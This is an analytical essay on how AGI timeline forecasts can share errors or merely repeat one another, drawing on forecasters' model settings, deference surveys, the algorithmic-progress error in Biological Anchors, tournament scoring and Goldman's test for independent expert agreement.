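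The panel's written reasons could help separate these. The first three waves alone produced 1.7 million words, which the Forecasting Research Institute uses to find the main sources of disagreement. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey in which forecasters who agreed on the direction of a forecast gave deeply different reasons for it. But the institute's summary of Wave 8 doesn't tally the evidence panelists cited for their AGI dates, so it is still unknown whether panelists with dates near 2050 relied on the same few charts.

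### Two forecasters and one model

The forecasts of Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project come closer to a controlled comparison, because the two now use the same model with different settings. They have worked together since at least January 2024, when they began drafting *AI 2027*. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their past medians for AGI, defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

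| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The April 2026 figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which moved both medians about a year and a half earlier. The gap between the two men's medians shrank from eleven years to three during their first fifteen months of work together, then settled at about four. In August 2026 both dates moved slightly earlier again, and one reader of the update quoted Kokotajlo's as November 2028. Another reader remarked that the two forecasts still hadn't moved closer together, and one of the forecasters replied that this was "somewhat concerning".

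Between December and April, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which AI could do all of a leading company's coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his from 2032 to mid-2030. Both had seen METR's new measurements, and both shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from about 5.5 months, to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, while Lifland's requirement was 125 years.

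In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland showed how much each difference mattered. With Kokotajlo's median settings, the model gives June 2028 for the Automated Coder. Changing the doubling time to Lifland's moves it to October 2028. Changing the required horizon as well moves it to December 2029, almost exactly the date from Lifland's own settings. So these two judgments account for nearly all of the difference between their model results. Lifland traced the larger one, the required horizon, to how reliable an Automated Coder must be and how to count the time of a task that many people do in parallel, neither of which can be settled from METR's chart.

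Going from a one-year horizon to a 125-year horizon takes about seven doublings. At 4.5 months each, they would add 31 months to the forecast, but in the model they added only 14 because later doublings come faster. They speed up partly because AI helps with AI research and partly because the model assumes that horizons grow faster than exponentially. Lifland and Kokotajlo both favour that assumption, which makes their dates closer than their judgments.

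The assumption can matter more than their differences. In December 2025 Kokotajlo calculated that, with his other settings unchanged, ordinary exponential growth would delay his Automated Coder date by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of recent models, the date would be 2030. A reader who saw only that the two men disagreed about doubling times and thresholds might not realize that they had chosen this assumption together.

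### Adjusting the model's answer

Neither forecaster simply reports the model's output. In December 2025 the model's median for the Automated Coder with Lifland's settings was late 2030, but his own forecast was mid-2032. He told readers of the AI Futures Project that he had added time mainly for mistakes and limitations he couldn't identify, and also because a shortage of training data might slow progress. He had made a similar adjustment to the group's previous model. Its output was December 2028, while his own median for a slightly stronger milestone was 2030. He later thought 2030 looked more accurate, which made him more willing to adjust again, but he adjusted by less because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

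He adjusted the other way for AGI, putting it about a year and a half earlier than the model did, because the model leaves out automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

Kokotajlo kept the model's median for the Automated Coder in December and widened the range around it. His intuition favoured an earlier date, but he thought the intuition was probably wrong. He also mentioned private information that pointed to somewhat shorter timelines. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August 2026, thought the model was too confident and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

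These adjustments are a check on the model, because each forecaster asked what it might have missed, but they are also the hardest part of a forecast for outsiders to inspect. Lifland described his largest remaining difference with Kokotajlo as one of "vibes". Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents will lead to an Automated Coder in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland feels that it will take longer.

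In the August update, the group's three methods gave Kokotajlo basically the same date for the Automated Coder. The methods were based on time horizons, revenue and "coding uplift" (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers). He was struck by the agreement and became slightly more confident.

His median estimates for the uplift method show how it can produce such a date. He put current uplift at 2 and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to 20. The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. That quantity has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. At his doubling time of five months, this would happen 21 months after August 2026, in spring 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, would give late 2027.

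Agreement among the three methods is weaker evidence than agreement among three forecasters would be, because one person chose the settings for all of them and they all use the model's projections of computing power and research progress. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose values before looking at the results, although Lifland had already seen the results of the simple uplift model when he chose his uplift settings. Still, Kokotajlo hadn't calculated the dates in advance, and the three methods could have given dates years apart.

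### How Greenblatt updated on METR's results

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, used the same METR trend in 2025 without the AI Futures Model. He forecast when AI research and development would be fully automated, which might happen before AGI. At the start of 2025, he gave full automation a 25% chance by the start of 2029 and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. After the release of GPT-5 that summer, he lowered these to 15% and 45%.

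He did this even though time horizons had been doubling faster than their historical rate. In January he had taken seriously the possibility of even faster progress in 2025, such as an eight-hour horizon by the time he wrote. That didn't happen, so he lowered his odds of automation by 2029, about three years away, from 1:3 to about 1:5.7. By Bayes's rule, this implies a likelihood ratio of a little over one half.

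A forecaster who had expected the historical doubling time of 210 days could have moved her date earlier after seeing the same points on the chart. Both responses could be reasonable, because the effect of a new measurement depends on what the forecaster already expected, which METR doesn't provide.

Greenblatt also set out the steps between the trend and his date. He expected doublings to take about 170 days, which would lead to an 80% success rate on one-month tasks in about four years. He thought automating research engineering would probably take around two more years, and automating the rest of AI research another three months to a year and a half. Simply adding these up gives a date between late 2031 and early 2033. Nearly half of the time until then comes from his judgments about what happens beyond the point where he was willing to extend the chart.

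Greenblatt said he disagreed with Kokotajlo about how long the later steps would take and about faster-than-exponential growth, the assumption that Kokotajlo and Lifland share. Greenblatt gave a 10% to 15% chance that such growth would double the average pace before AI could handle one-month tasks reliably, and he put Kokotajlo's figure at about 35%. That August Kokotajlo also moved his AGI median, to the end of 2029, and said after a conversation with Greenblatt that he agreed with the direction of his argument. Both therefore thought the evidence supported later dates, but they disagreed about how much later.

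Forecasters' judgments can also shift without new evidence. In a LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, another forecaster first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After checking his numbers more carefully, he found that he was close to Lifland on both milestones, and he remarked that his views weren't very stable on reflection. Agreement between forecasters shouldn't count for much if it depends on when one of them does the calculation.

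### Combining a model with people who have read it

Epoch AI's review of timeline forecasts from 2022 and early 2023 divided them into model-based and judgment-based forecasts. Model-based forecasts are the output of an explicit model, such as Bio Anchors. Judgment-based forecasts come from a person or group without such a model, such as the Metaculus forecasting platform or Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong track records. Epoch AI compared model-based forecasts to a prior, the starting point for a forecast, and judgment-based forecasts to a posterior, what someone believes after taking everything into account. People who make judgment-based forecasts may already have used the models.

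Eight members of Epoch AI's staff rated how far they trusted each of five models, with weights adding up to one. Their weights for Bio Anchors ranged from 0.14 to 0.83. To combine the models, Epoch AI used a weighted average:

combined probability = weight of model 1 × its probability + weight of model 2 × its probability + …

Using the published 2050 figures, the person who gave Bio Anchors a weight of 0.83 would get a combined probability of about 40%, and the person who gave it 0.14 would get about 16%. These colleagues were weighing the same five models, whose outputs were already fixed, so they disagreed only about how much to trust each one.

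Epoch AI combined the judgment-based forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which it considered better practice when the forecasters had already taken everything into account. This gave a 57% chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2050, compared with 27% for the models. Epoch AI didn't merge the two results.

Averaging models with forecasts based on them could count Bio Anchors twice. Suppose a reader trusts two models equally: Bio Anchors, which gives a 47% chance of AGI by 2050, and a model based on historical base rates, which gives 11%. Her average is 29%. She then finds a forecaster who has read the same two models, has no other important evidence, and gives Bio Anchors a weight of 0.8. His forecast is 40%. If she averages all three numbers equally, she gets 33%, and her effective weight on Bio Anchors rises from 50% to 60%. With five such forecasters, she gets 37%, and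 her effective weight on Bio Anchors is 71%.

That change might be sensible. If she thinks these forecasters are good judges of models, their trust in Bio Anchors is a reason to trust it more, and with enough of them her average would approach their 40%. But she is double counting if she treats their forecasts as evidence about AI beyond the two models, because the forecasts contain none. To tell which she is doing, she has to know what the forecasters read. She can then leave the models out and average only the forecasters' weights with her own.

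Separating models from people's judgments still leaves overlap among the judgments. Epoch AI's judgment-based list included Cotra's personal forecast, which she derived from an updated version of her own model, and Karnofsky's, which drew on several of the models in the review. Staff who trusted Bio Anchors more also tended to give more weight to Cotra's personal forecast. Averaging limits the effect of this overlap, since two identical forecasts have the same average as one. If Epoch AI had multiplied the odds instead, the overlap would have pushed the result towards overconfidence.

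### What disagreement proves

Forecasters who share evidence can still reach different dates. Cotra and the superforecasters got different answers from Bio Anchors, as did Lifland and Kokotajlo from the AI Futures Model and Epoch AI's staff from a fixed set of models. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), which describes a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, also notes significant disagreement about what measurements of AI's research abilities imply. So the double-counting view is wrong if it holds that anyone could predict a forecaster's date from her reading list.

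Forecasters can agree without having judged the evidence separately. Suppose half of all competent forecasters extend recent trends, and all of them expect AGI by 2040. The other half rely on historical base rates, and none of them expect it by then. If a reader picks five forecasters at random, there is only about a 3% chance that all five will expect AGI by 2040. That result would surprise her, but she would learn only that she had picked five people who extend trends. Their agreement wouldn't help her decide whether extending trends is the right method.

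Something like this may have happened at Samotsvety. Its forecast AGI timelines became much shorter between September 2022 and January 2023, and Epoch AI attributed a large part of the change to the team's shift from base-rate models to models of AI's inputs, such as computing power. Both kinds of model were already available, but the team changed how it weighed them. Because many members made the same change, the reliability of their later agreement depended on whether that change was right.

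The AI Futures forecasters differ more visibly, and in August 2026 Lifland's and Kokotajlo's dates for AGI were still years apart. Their disagreements are good evidence that they can resist each other's conclusions, but much weaker evidence about the assumptions they never disagreed on and could all be wrong about, such as faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons.

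## When forecasters copy each other or err together

Averaging forecasts shrinks their private errors but leaves their shared error untouched. If the private errors are independent of each other and as likely to be early as late, then for the average of n forecasts:

expected squared error = (shared error)² + (variance of the private errors) / n

The average forecast's squared error is typically the square of the shared error plus the variance of the private errors (the square of their typical size) divided by the number of forecasters. The square root of that sum is the average's typical error in years. If the shared error is 4 years and private errors are typically 6, a single forecaster is typically off by 7.2 years (the square root of 16 + 36). The average of ten is typically off by 4.4 years (the square root of 16 + 3.6), and the average of a million would still be off by about 4.

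Most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few forecasts. Five forecasts give 80% of the reduction in squared error that averaging can achieve, and ten give 90%.

Economic forecasts behave much like this. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected economists' predictions since 1968. Averaging many forecasts of economic growth reduced the squared error only to about 80% of a single forecaster's, while averaging inflation forecasts reduced it to about 60%. Five to ten forecasters were enough for most of the gain. Averaging helped less with growth, which the economists agreed about more closely than inflation. If AGI forecasts resembled growth forecasts, and one person's typical error were again 7.2 years, averaging any number of forecasts would reduce it only to about 6.4 years.

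Some of that shared error comes from events no one could have foreseen. An oil shock throws off every inflation forecast at once, and a war that cut off the supply of chips could do the same to AGI timelines. But forecasters can also add to the shared error by copying each other or relying on the same assumption.

### What copying does to an average

Suppose one forecaster publishes first, and everyone else then moves their date halfway towards hers. Half of her private error is now in every other forecast, so averaging no longer cancels it out. The table shows the typical error, in years, of the average forecast, again assuming 4 years of shared error and 6 years of private error.

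| Forecasters averaged | All forecast separately | The others move halfway to the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Each person who moves still lowers their own typical error, from 7.2 years to 5.8, because the average of her date and theirs is more accurate than either alone. A forecaster who wants to be right therefore has a good reason to copy, even though the group's average gets worse when everyone does it.

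The group also looks more united. Two people who forecast separately would typically be 8.5 years apart, but two who have both moved halfway towards the first date would be only about 4 years apart. A reader who takes close agreement as a sign of accuracy would put more trust in the group that moved, though its average is worse.

### How an information cascade forms

In the extreme case, forecasters stop contributing judgment of their own. Economists call this an information cascade, and it can happen even if everyone reasons well. Suppose forecasters take turns saying whether the shared evidence points to AGI by 2032. Each interprets the evidence correctly 70% of the time and hears the earlier answers but not the reasoning behind them.

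1. The first forecaster thinks the evidence points to "yes", and says so.
2. The second also thinks it points to "yes", and says so. If he had thought "no", the two opinions would have cancelled out, and we can assume he would have gone with his own.
3. The third thinks it points to "no". But she can tell that the first two both thought "yes", and she has no reason to think she is more reliable than they are. With two opinions against one, she says "yes".
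4. The fourth realises that the third would have said "yes" whatever she thought, so her answer tells him nothing. He is in the same position as she was, and he says "yes" too. So does everyone after him.

A hundred forecasters who all say "yes" in this way have contributed only two judgments. If the first two answers differ, they cancel and the process starts again with the next pair. The cascade begins with the first pair that agrees. That pair, and therefore the whole group, interprets the evidence correctly with probability 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%, however many people join. If 101 people had answered separately, the majority would almost never have been wrong.

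The example depends on yes-or-no answers. If the third forecaster had given a probability, she would have said 70%, instead of the 93% she would have given if her own judgment had also been "yes". The fourth could have worked out her judgment from that number. Prominent AGI forecasters publish probabilities, and many explain their reasoning at length, so a complete cascade among them is unlikely. It is easier to imagine one among the much larger number of people who repeat a median year without saying where they got it.

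### Clarke's ten people

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke suspected that only a small fraction of those who reported timelines had formed an independent impression, meaning a view based on the arguments alone. If so, people were treating each other's dates as separate judgments when everything they knew came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". He feared that they would become overconfident and that groups of friends would settle on similar dates for no good reason. He suggested that anyone who gave a date should also say whom they were deferring to, for example by saying that they had spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Bio Anchors.

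The figure of ten was an illustration, and Clarke had no measurements at that point. One commenter described a small example of what Clarke had in mind. In 2018, more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI was about to pass a certain threshold. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so, and a couple of them traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. They were right, and AI passed the threshold about a year later, but their agreement provided only about as much evidence as one well-informed opinion. Anyone who wanted to check that opinion needed to ask Hassabis.

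Another commenter thought deference was more common than it looks. If someone says AGI is ten years away and gives technical reasons, a listener may believe she is responding to the reasons when she is mostly trusting the speaker. She also hears only the arguments the speaker chose to pass on. A reply under the post said that a person who finds an argument convincing and builds it into her own view isn't deferring. That may be the better use of the word, but if the argument has a flaw, everyone it convinces will make the same mistake, whether or not they deferred.

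### A survey of whom people defer to

Clarke followed the post with a survey. In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, where people often discuss AGI timelines, named up to three people or sources they deferred to most on the subject. In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke and McCaffary (2023) reported that the top two answers were Ajeya Cotra and the respondent's own independent impression, each at least twice as common as any of the rest. The next most common were Kokotajlo, Karnofsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Weighting first choices more heavily changed the order slightly but not the overall result.

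Clarke and McCaffary also grouped people whose views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Bio Anchors in one cluster, and Yudkowsky and his institute in another. A respondent who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano had therefore listed fewer than three separate opinions.

The results fit Clarke's suspicion that a few people have a lot of influence, but they also show that many respondents thought they had views of their own. Both findings are uncertain. Anyone could take the survey, and people with independent views may have been keener to respond. Respondents may also have overstated their independence, since it is more flattering to say you worked something out yourself. One reader suggested retitling the results "Who do people claim to defer to?" Clarke and McCaffary didn't say how much effort makes a view independent, so respondents may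 have used different standards. Some of the people named less often may themselves have deferred to Cotra or Yudkowsky, in which case the sources were more concentrated than the survey suggests.

### Which way deference moved the dates

Clarke warned about overconfidence but did not say whether copied dates were too early or too late. When another participant in an online discussion worried that confident talk of short timelines might start a cascade, Kokotajlo answered that cascades were a major problem, but he thought that without them people's timelines would be shorter on average, at least in his community.

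He offered two pieces of evidence and called both weak. He had asked readers of one of his posts for their independent impressions and their all-things-considered views, and the independent impressions gave notably shorter timelines. He also thought that people who expected AGI within fifteen years often kept quiet, or were vague about their reasons, because they feared the arguments could be dangerous. He added that the public finds short timelines stranger than long ones, so stating them carries more stigma.

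The poll asked the right two questions, because the difference between the answers measures how far deference moved each person. But the respondents had chosen to read a post by a well-known advocate of short timelines. If they began with earlier dates than the people they respected, any deference would have moved their dates later, whether or not there was a cascade. Another forecaster says that accounting for other people's views also lengthens their own median, though it raises the probability they give to AGI arriving very soon. This forecaster usually publishes something closer to their independent impression, to avoid contributing to a cascade.

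Counting independent sources can't correct for forecasters who keep their views private. Suppose that forecasters all work separately and half of them expect AGI within fifteen years, but only a third of that half publish their forecasts, while everyone with a later date publishes theirs. Three-quarters of published forecasts will then have later dates, and a reader who averages them will get a later date than forecasters as a whole believe.

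### Whether readers discount repeated sources

Copying would do less harm if readers allowed for it, but experiments outside AI have given mixed results on whether they do. *Social influence and informational independence* (Sulik, Bahrami and Deroy, 2020) describes two earlier studies that reached opposite conclusions. In one, by Mercier and Miton, people heard three friends' opinions of a restaurant and gave them less weight if all three mentioned that the same person had found it disappointing. In the other, by Yousif, Aboody and Keil, people read newspaper articles about Japan's economy and were no less confident when all the optimistic articles quoted the same economist than when each quoted a different one.

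Sulik and colleagues thought both designs had problems. Mentioning Peter may have suggested that the friends hadn't tried the restaurant themselves, and the newspaper articles were long and technical. So they ran a simpler test with 200 people recruited online. Each participant estimated a fictional candidate's chance of becoming mayor, saw five cartoon townspeople watching television news, learned what they thought of the candidate's chances, and then gave a final estimate. In one version the five townspeople were watching four different channels, and in the other, four were watching the same channel and one was watching another.

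Participants moved towards the townspeople's opinion by about the same amount in both versions. With movement measured as a percentage of the gap between a participant's first estimate and the townspeople's average, the 95% confidence interval ruled out a difference of more than about six percentage points between versions. Whether participants heard that the townspeople chose their channels or that the channels were random also made no clear difference.

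A perfect reasoner might not have discounted the townspeople's views heavily either, since four people who watch the same broadcast still have to judge for themselves what it implies about the election. The participants couldn't hear the broadcast, so they couldn't tell how much judgment it required. Ignoring repetition is more clearly a mistake in the newspaper study, where articles that quote the same economist mostly repeat one opinion.

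None of these experiments used experts or questions about technology. But they made the common source easy to see, by naming it or drawing it on the screen. A reader who sees five AGI medians on social media usually doesn't know what each forecaster read or whom they talked to, so she is unlikely to do better than the participants did.

### The wrong number in Biological Anchors

Forecasters can share an assumption even if they never copy each other's dates. Cotra's Bio Anchors model is the best-documented example, because real values are now available for several of its inputs. John Crox compared the model's inputs, and those of Tom Davidson's 2023 update, with data from Epoch AI, and Scott Alexander used this comparison in a review for Astral Codex Ten.

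Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. But they expected "effective compute", the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, and it grew by a factor of 10.7. After five years, that difference makes the forecast too low by a factor of about 230. Alexander estimated that the model required effective compute to grow by a factor of roughly a trillion, which takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

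Most of the error came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra had put at 30% a year when it was really about 200%. Her main source was a paper by Hernandez and Brown, who had measured how much computing power successive models needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. That amount halved about every 16 months, so efficiency rose by about 68% a year. Cotra chose a much lower rate because she thought researchers would find it easier to improve on a narrow test than on the much broader abilities that transformative AI would need.

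On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the error was the difference between the paper's 68% and the real figure, and about one-third came from Cotra's adjustment. Another forecaster who took the paper at face value would still have made about two-thirds of the error. Later research found that algorithms seem to improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, so the paper was misleading about the most advanced AI. The only other systematic study Cotra knew of was from 2013, mostly before the boom in deep learning.

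Davidson's update shows how such an error can persist after a second expert revises the model. He improved the model by letting AI speed up AI research, a substantial change that moved the median from 2053 to 2043, but he kept a similar figure for algorithmic progress. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version, it gave 2030. A reader in 2023 might have taken Davidson's agreement with Cotra that AGI was decades away as a check on her work, but it wasn't a check on her figure for algorithmic progress, the input that mattered most.

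Critics mostly missed the error too. Many attacked the comparisons with brains and evolution, the strangest part of the report, but Alexander found that removing all but the most plausible one barely changes the result. The blogger Nostalgebraist mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, correctly guessed that it would be faster than the report assumed, though he had two more years of data. He also objected that using single values for such inputs, instead of ranges, made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median forecast in early 2026.

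A reader of the review suggested instead that social pressure may have already fixed a respectable answer around 2050, so that if the figure for algorithms had been higher, some other input would have been lower. He pointed out that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she said the change came mostly from thinking and talking with people rather than from events. Alexander replied that he doubted this explanation after looking into the details, because Cotra had only one relevant study to work from and most of her other inputs were about right. The two explanations are hard to separate with a single model, but under either one, people who relied on the report shared its error.

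### The tournament's AI questions

Since Bio Anchors, groups of forecasters have been scored on many short-range questions about AI. An early set came from contests that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Superforecasters from the company Hypermind were the furthest off, while the Metaculus community and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated. By the second year machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

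The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament produced similar results with different people. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions and reported how much probability each group had given to the actual outcomes of the AI questions.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
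| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts did better on all four, but they too had thought the actual outcome unlikely on most of them. On the full set of 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

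In the tournament, the median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation, so the errors they didn't share were large and partly cancelled out. But there was no evidence that the median forecasts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute noted that such rules did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

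### Todd's scoring of 2025 and 2026

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) made a wider comparison covering the eighteen months to October 2026. He scored his own predictions alongside those of superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and the public. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, and he joined the LEAP panel later that year. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

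| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average for every group) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
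| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The mathematics forecast missed by the most, about 28 years. Todd was wrong about it too. He had given a 7% chance that AI would do this by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

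He gave two reasons for his other misses. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb quickly once it starts to move. Many forecasters could have made the same two mistakes without copying each other.

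Company leaders were the exception, and by Todd's reckoning were slightly too optimistic. It would have been better to assume that what they promised in six months would take six to eighteen. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this was probably not yet true even at Anthropic.

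Leaders may have done well because they had better evidence. They use new models before anyone else and know how much computing power their companies have ordered. They may also have been lucky, because they have commercial reasons to promise fast progress and everyone else happened to underestimate it. Their forecasts deserve extra weight in future if they had better evidence, but if they were lucky, they will be the least accurate group as soon as progress slows. Amodei's miss was about his own company, where he had the best information, which is slight evidence for luck.

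### Forecasts that were right or too early

Some predictions of AI progress were too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they later raised to about 75%. The scenario described the course of events they thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecasts, so their medians weren't necessarily too early by as much. But they underestimated revenue. Their scenario gave the leading AI company an annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

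Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the median forecasts from a survey of another group with results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. The forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. In August 2025, by contrast, Todd expected only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel. So the panel's error on this benchmark was avoidable, and not all informed people shared it.

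Forecasters of every kind were also right that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026. And they don't underestimate all technology. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

### How many separate mistakes there were

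When most forecasts miss in the same direction, they probably share a large error. If errors particular to each forecaster had dominated, about as many forecasts would have been too high as too low. But counting each miss as separate evidence exaggerates how much we have learned, because one surprise can cause many of them.

In the 2022 tournament, for example, the outcomes of the four AI questions were closely related. Companies built larger language models and trained them better, and scores rose on all kinds of tests. If we treat the superforecasters as one person and the outcomes as unrelated, that person gave all four about a 1 in 32,000 chance of happening (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023), and must have had a seriously wrong picture of AI. If the four outcomes depended entirely on the improvement in language models, the chance of all four could have been as high as 2.3%, the probability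 of the least likely one. A good forecaster who answers many questions will sometimes be surprised by an event with a 2.3% chance. For the experts, the same calculation gives about 1 in 500 if the outcomes were unrelated and up to 8.6% if they weren't.

The truth is somewhere between these extremes, but the later misses make the innocent explanation harder to accept. Superforecasters underestimated AI in Steinhardt's contests, in the 2022 tournament, and again on the LEAP panel in 2025. By then they had seen several years of fast progress and could have adjusted. The LEAP misses partly reflect a second development that few people expected, the faster trend that began in 2024. Even so, two or three surprises in the same direction are much better evidence of a shared error than dozens of misses caused by a single surprise.

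One possible cause is that superforecasters share a habit of assuming slow change. They earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions, where that assumption is often right, but it would lead them to underestimate progress whenever a technology accelerates. If so, a hundred superforecasters who agree that AGI is far away provide little more reassurance than ten. However, their forecasts for carbon capture were too high, so this habit can't be the whole explanation.

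### From short-range scores to AGI dates

One way to correct AGI timelines is to adjust them by the amount that forecasters have missed on short-range questions. Lifland and Kokotajlo did a version of this with their scenario, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to push the real dates later still, before allowing for AI's help with research.

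This kind of correction assumes that the measured quantities keep their relation to AGI. When AI reached 94% on FrontierMath years ahead of Todd's forecast, a forecaster could conclude that AGI was closer than she had thought, or she could keep her date and conclude that FrontierMath was a poorer guide to AGI. The second response is sometimes an excuse, but it has some support, because AI has far exceeded expectations in mathematics while output and employment have changed about as little as forecasters predicted.

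It is also unclear whether the people with the best short-range scores should be trusted on long-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their views on risks to humanity by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants were about as worried, on average, as the least accurate quarter. This comparison covered risk rather than AGI dates, and few of the 38 questions concerned AI, so it is only indirect evidence about timelines. A more direct test will come in 2030, because the tournament asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

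Forecasters can also make the same correction. By late 2026 most people who followed the subject knew that AI had progressed faster than earlier forecasts predicted, and many moved their dates forward in response to the same few reports. If they all made a similar adjustment, their new dates will agree about as closely as the old ones did, and if that adjustment was too large, the new dates will all be too early.

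## How to tell redundant agreement from convergent judgment

When two forecasters give the same date, a reader can seldom reconstruct how either of them reached it. Philosophers have worked on a simpler version of this problem, in which a non-expert has to decide how much it matters that several experts agree. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) proposed a test for whether a second believer adds anything to the first.

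### Goldman's test

Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, because they are right whenever he is right. But they are also wrong whenever he is wrong, so counting them would be a mistake. A second person's belief adds support only if that person is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false:

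P(second believes it | first believes it, and it is true) > P(second believes it | first believes it, and it is false)

Suppose the claim is that AI will outdo human AI researchers in 2027, and the first forecaster would believe it with probability 0.7 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. A reader who starts at even odds and learns that he believes it multiplies her odds by 0.7/0.3 and arrives at 70%. If a second forecaster agrees, she multiplies the top of that fraction by the chance that he would agree with the first if the claim is true, and the bottom by the chance that he would if it is false. A pure follower always agrees, so both chances are 1 and the fraction doesn't change. She stays at 70% however many followers she adds.

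The result is the same if the follower repeats only 80% of what the first forecaster believes, as long as he does so equally often when the belief is true and when it is false. The odds are then 0.56 to 0.24, or 70%. Goldman called such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

Copying is less of a problem if the copier checks for mistakes. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a student who copies a classmate's exam answers but has a 50% chance of finding and correcting any mistake. The table includes a forecaster who checks copied answers in the same way and never rejects a correct one.

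| How the second forecaster works | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Reader's probability if both believe the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Copies 80% of the time, regardless of truth | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Copies, but finds half of the mistakes | 100% | 50% | 82% |
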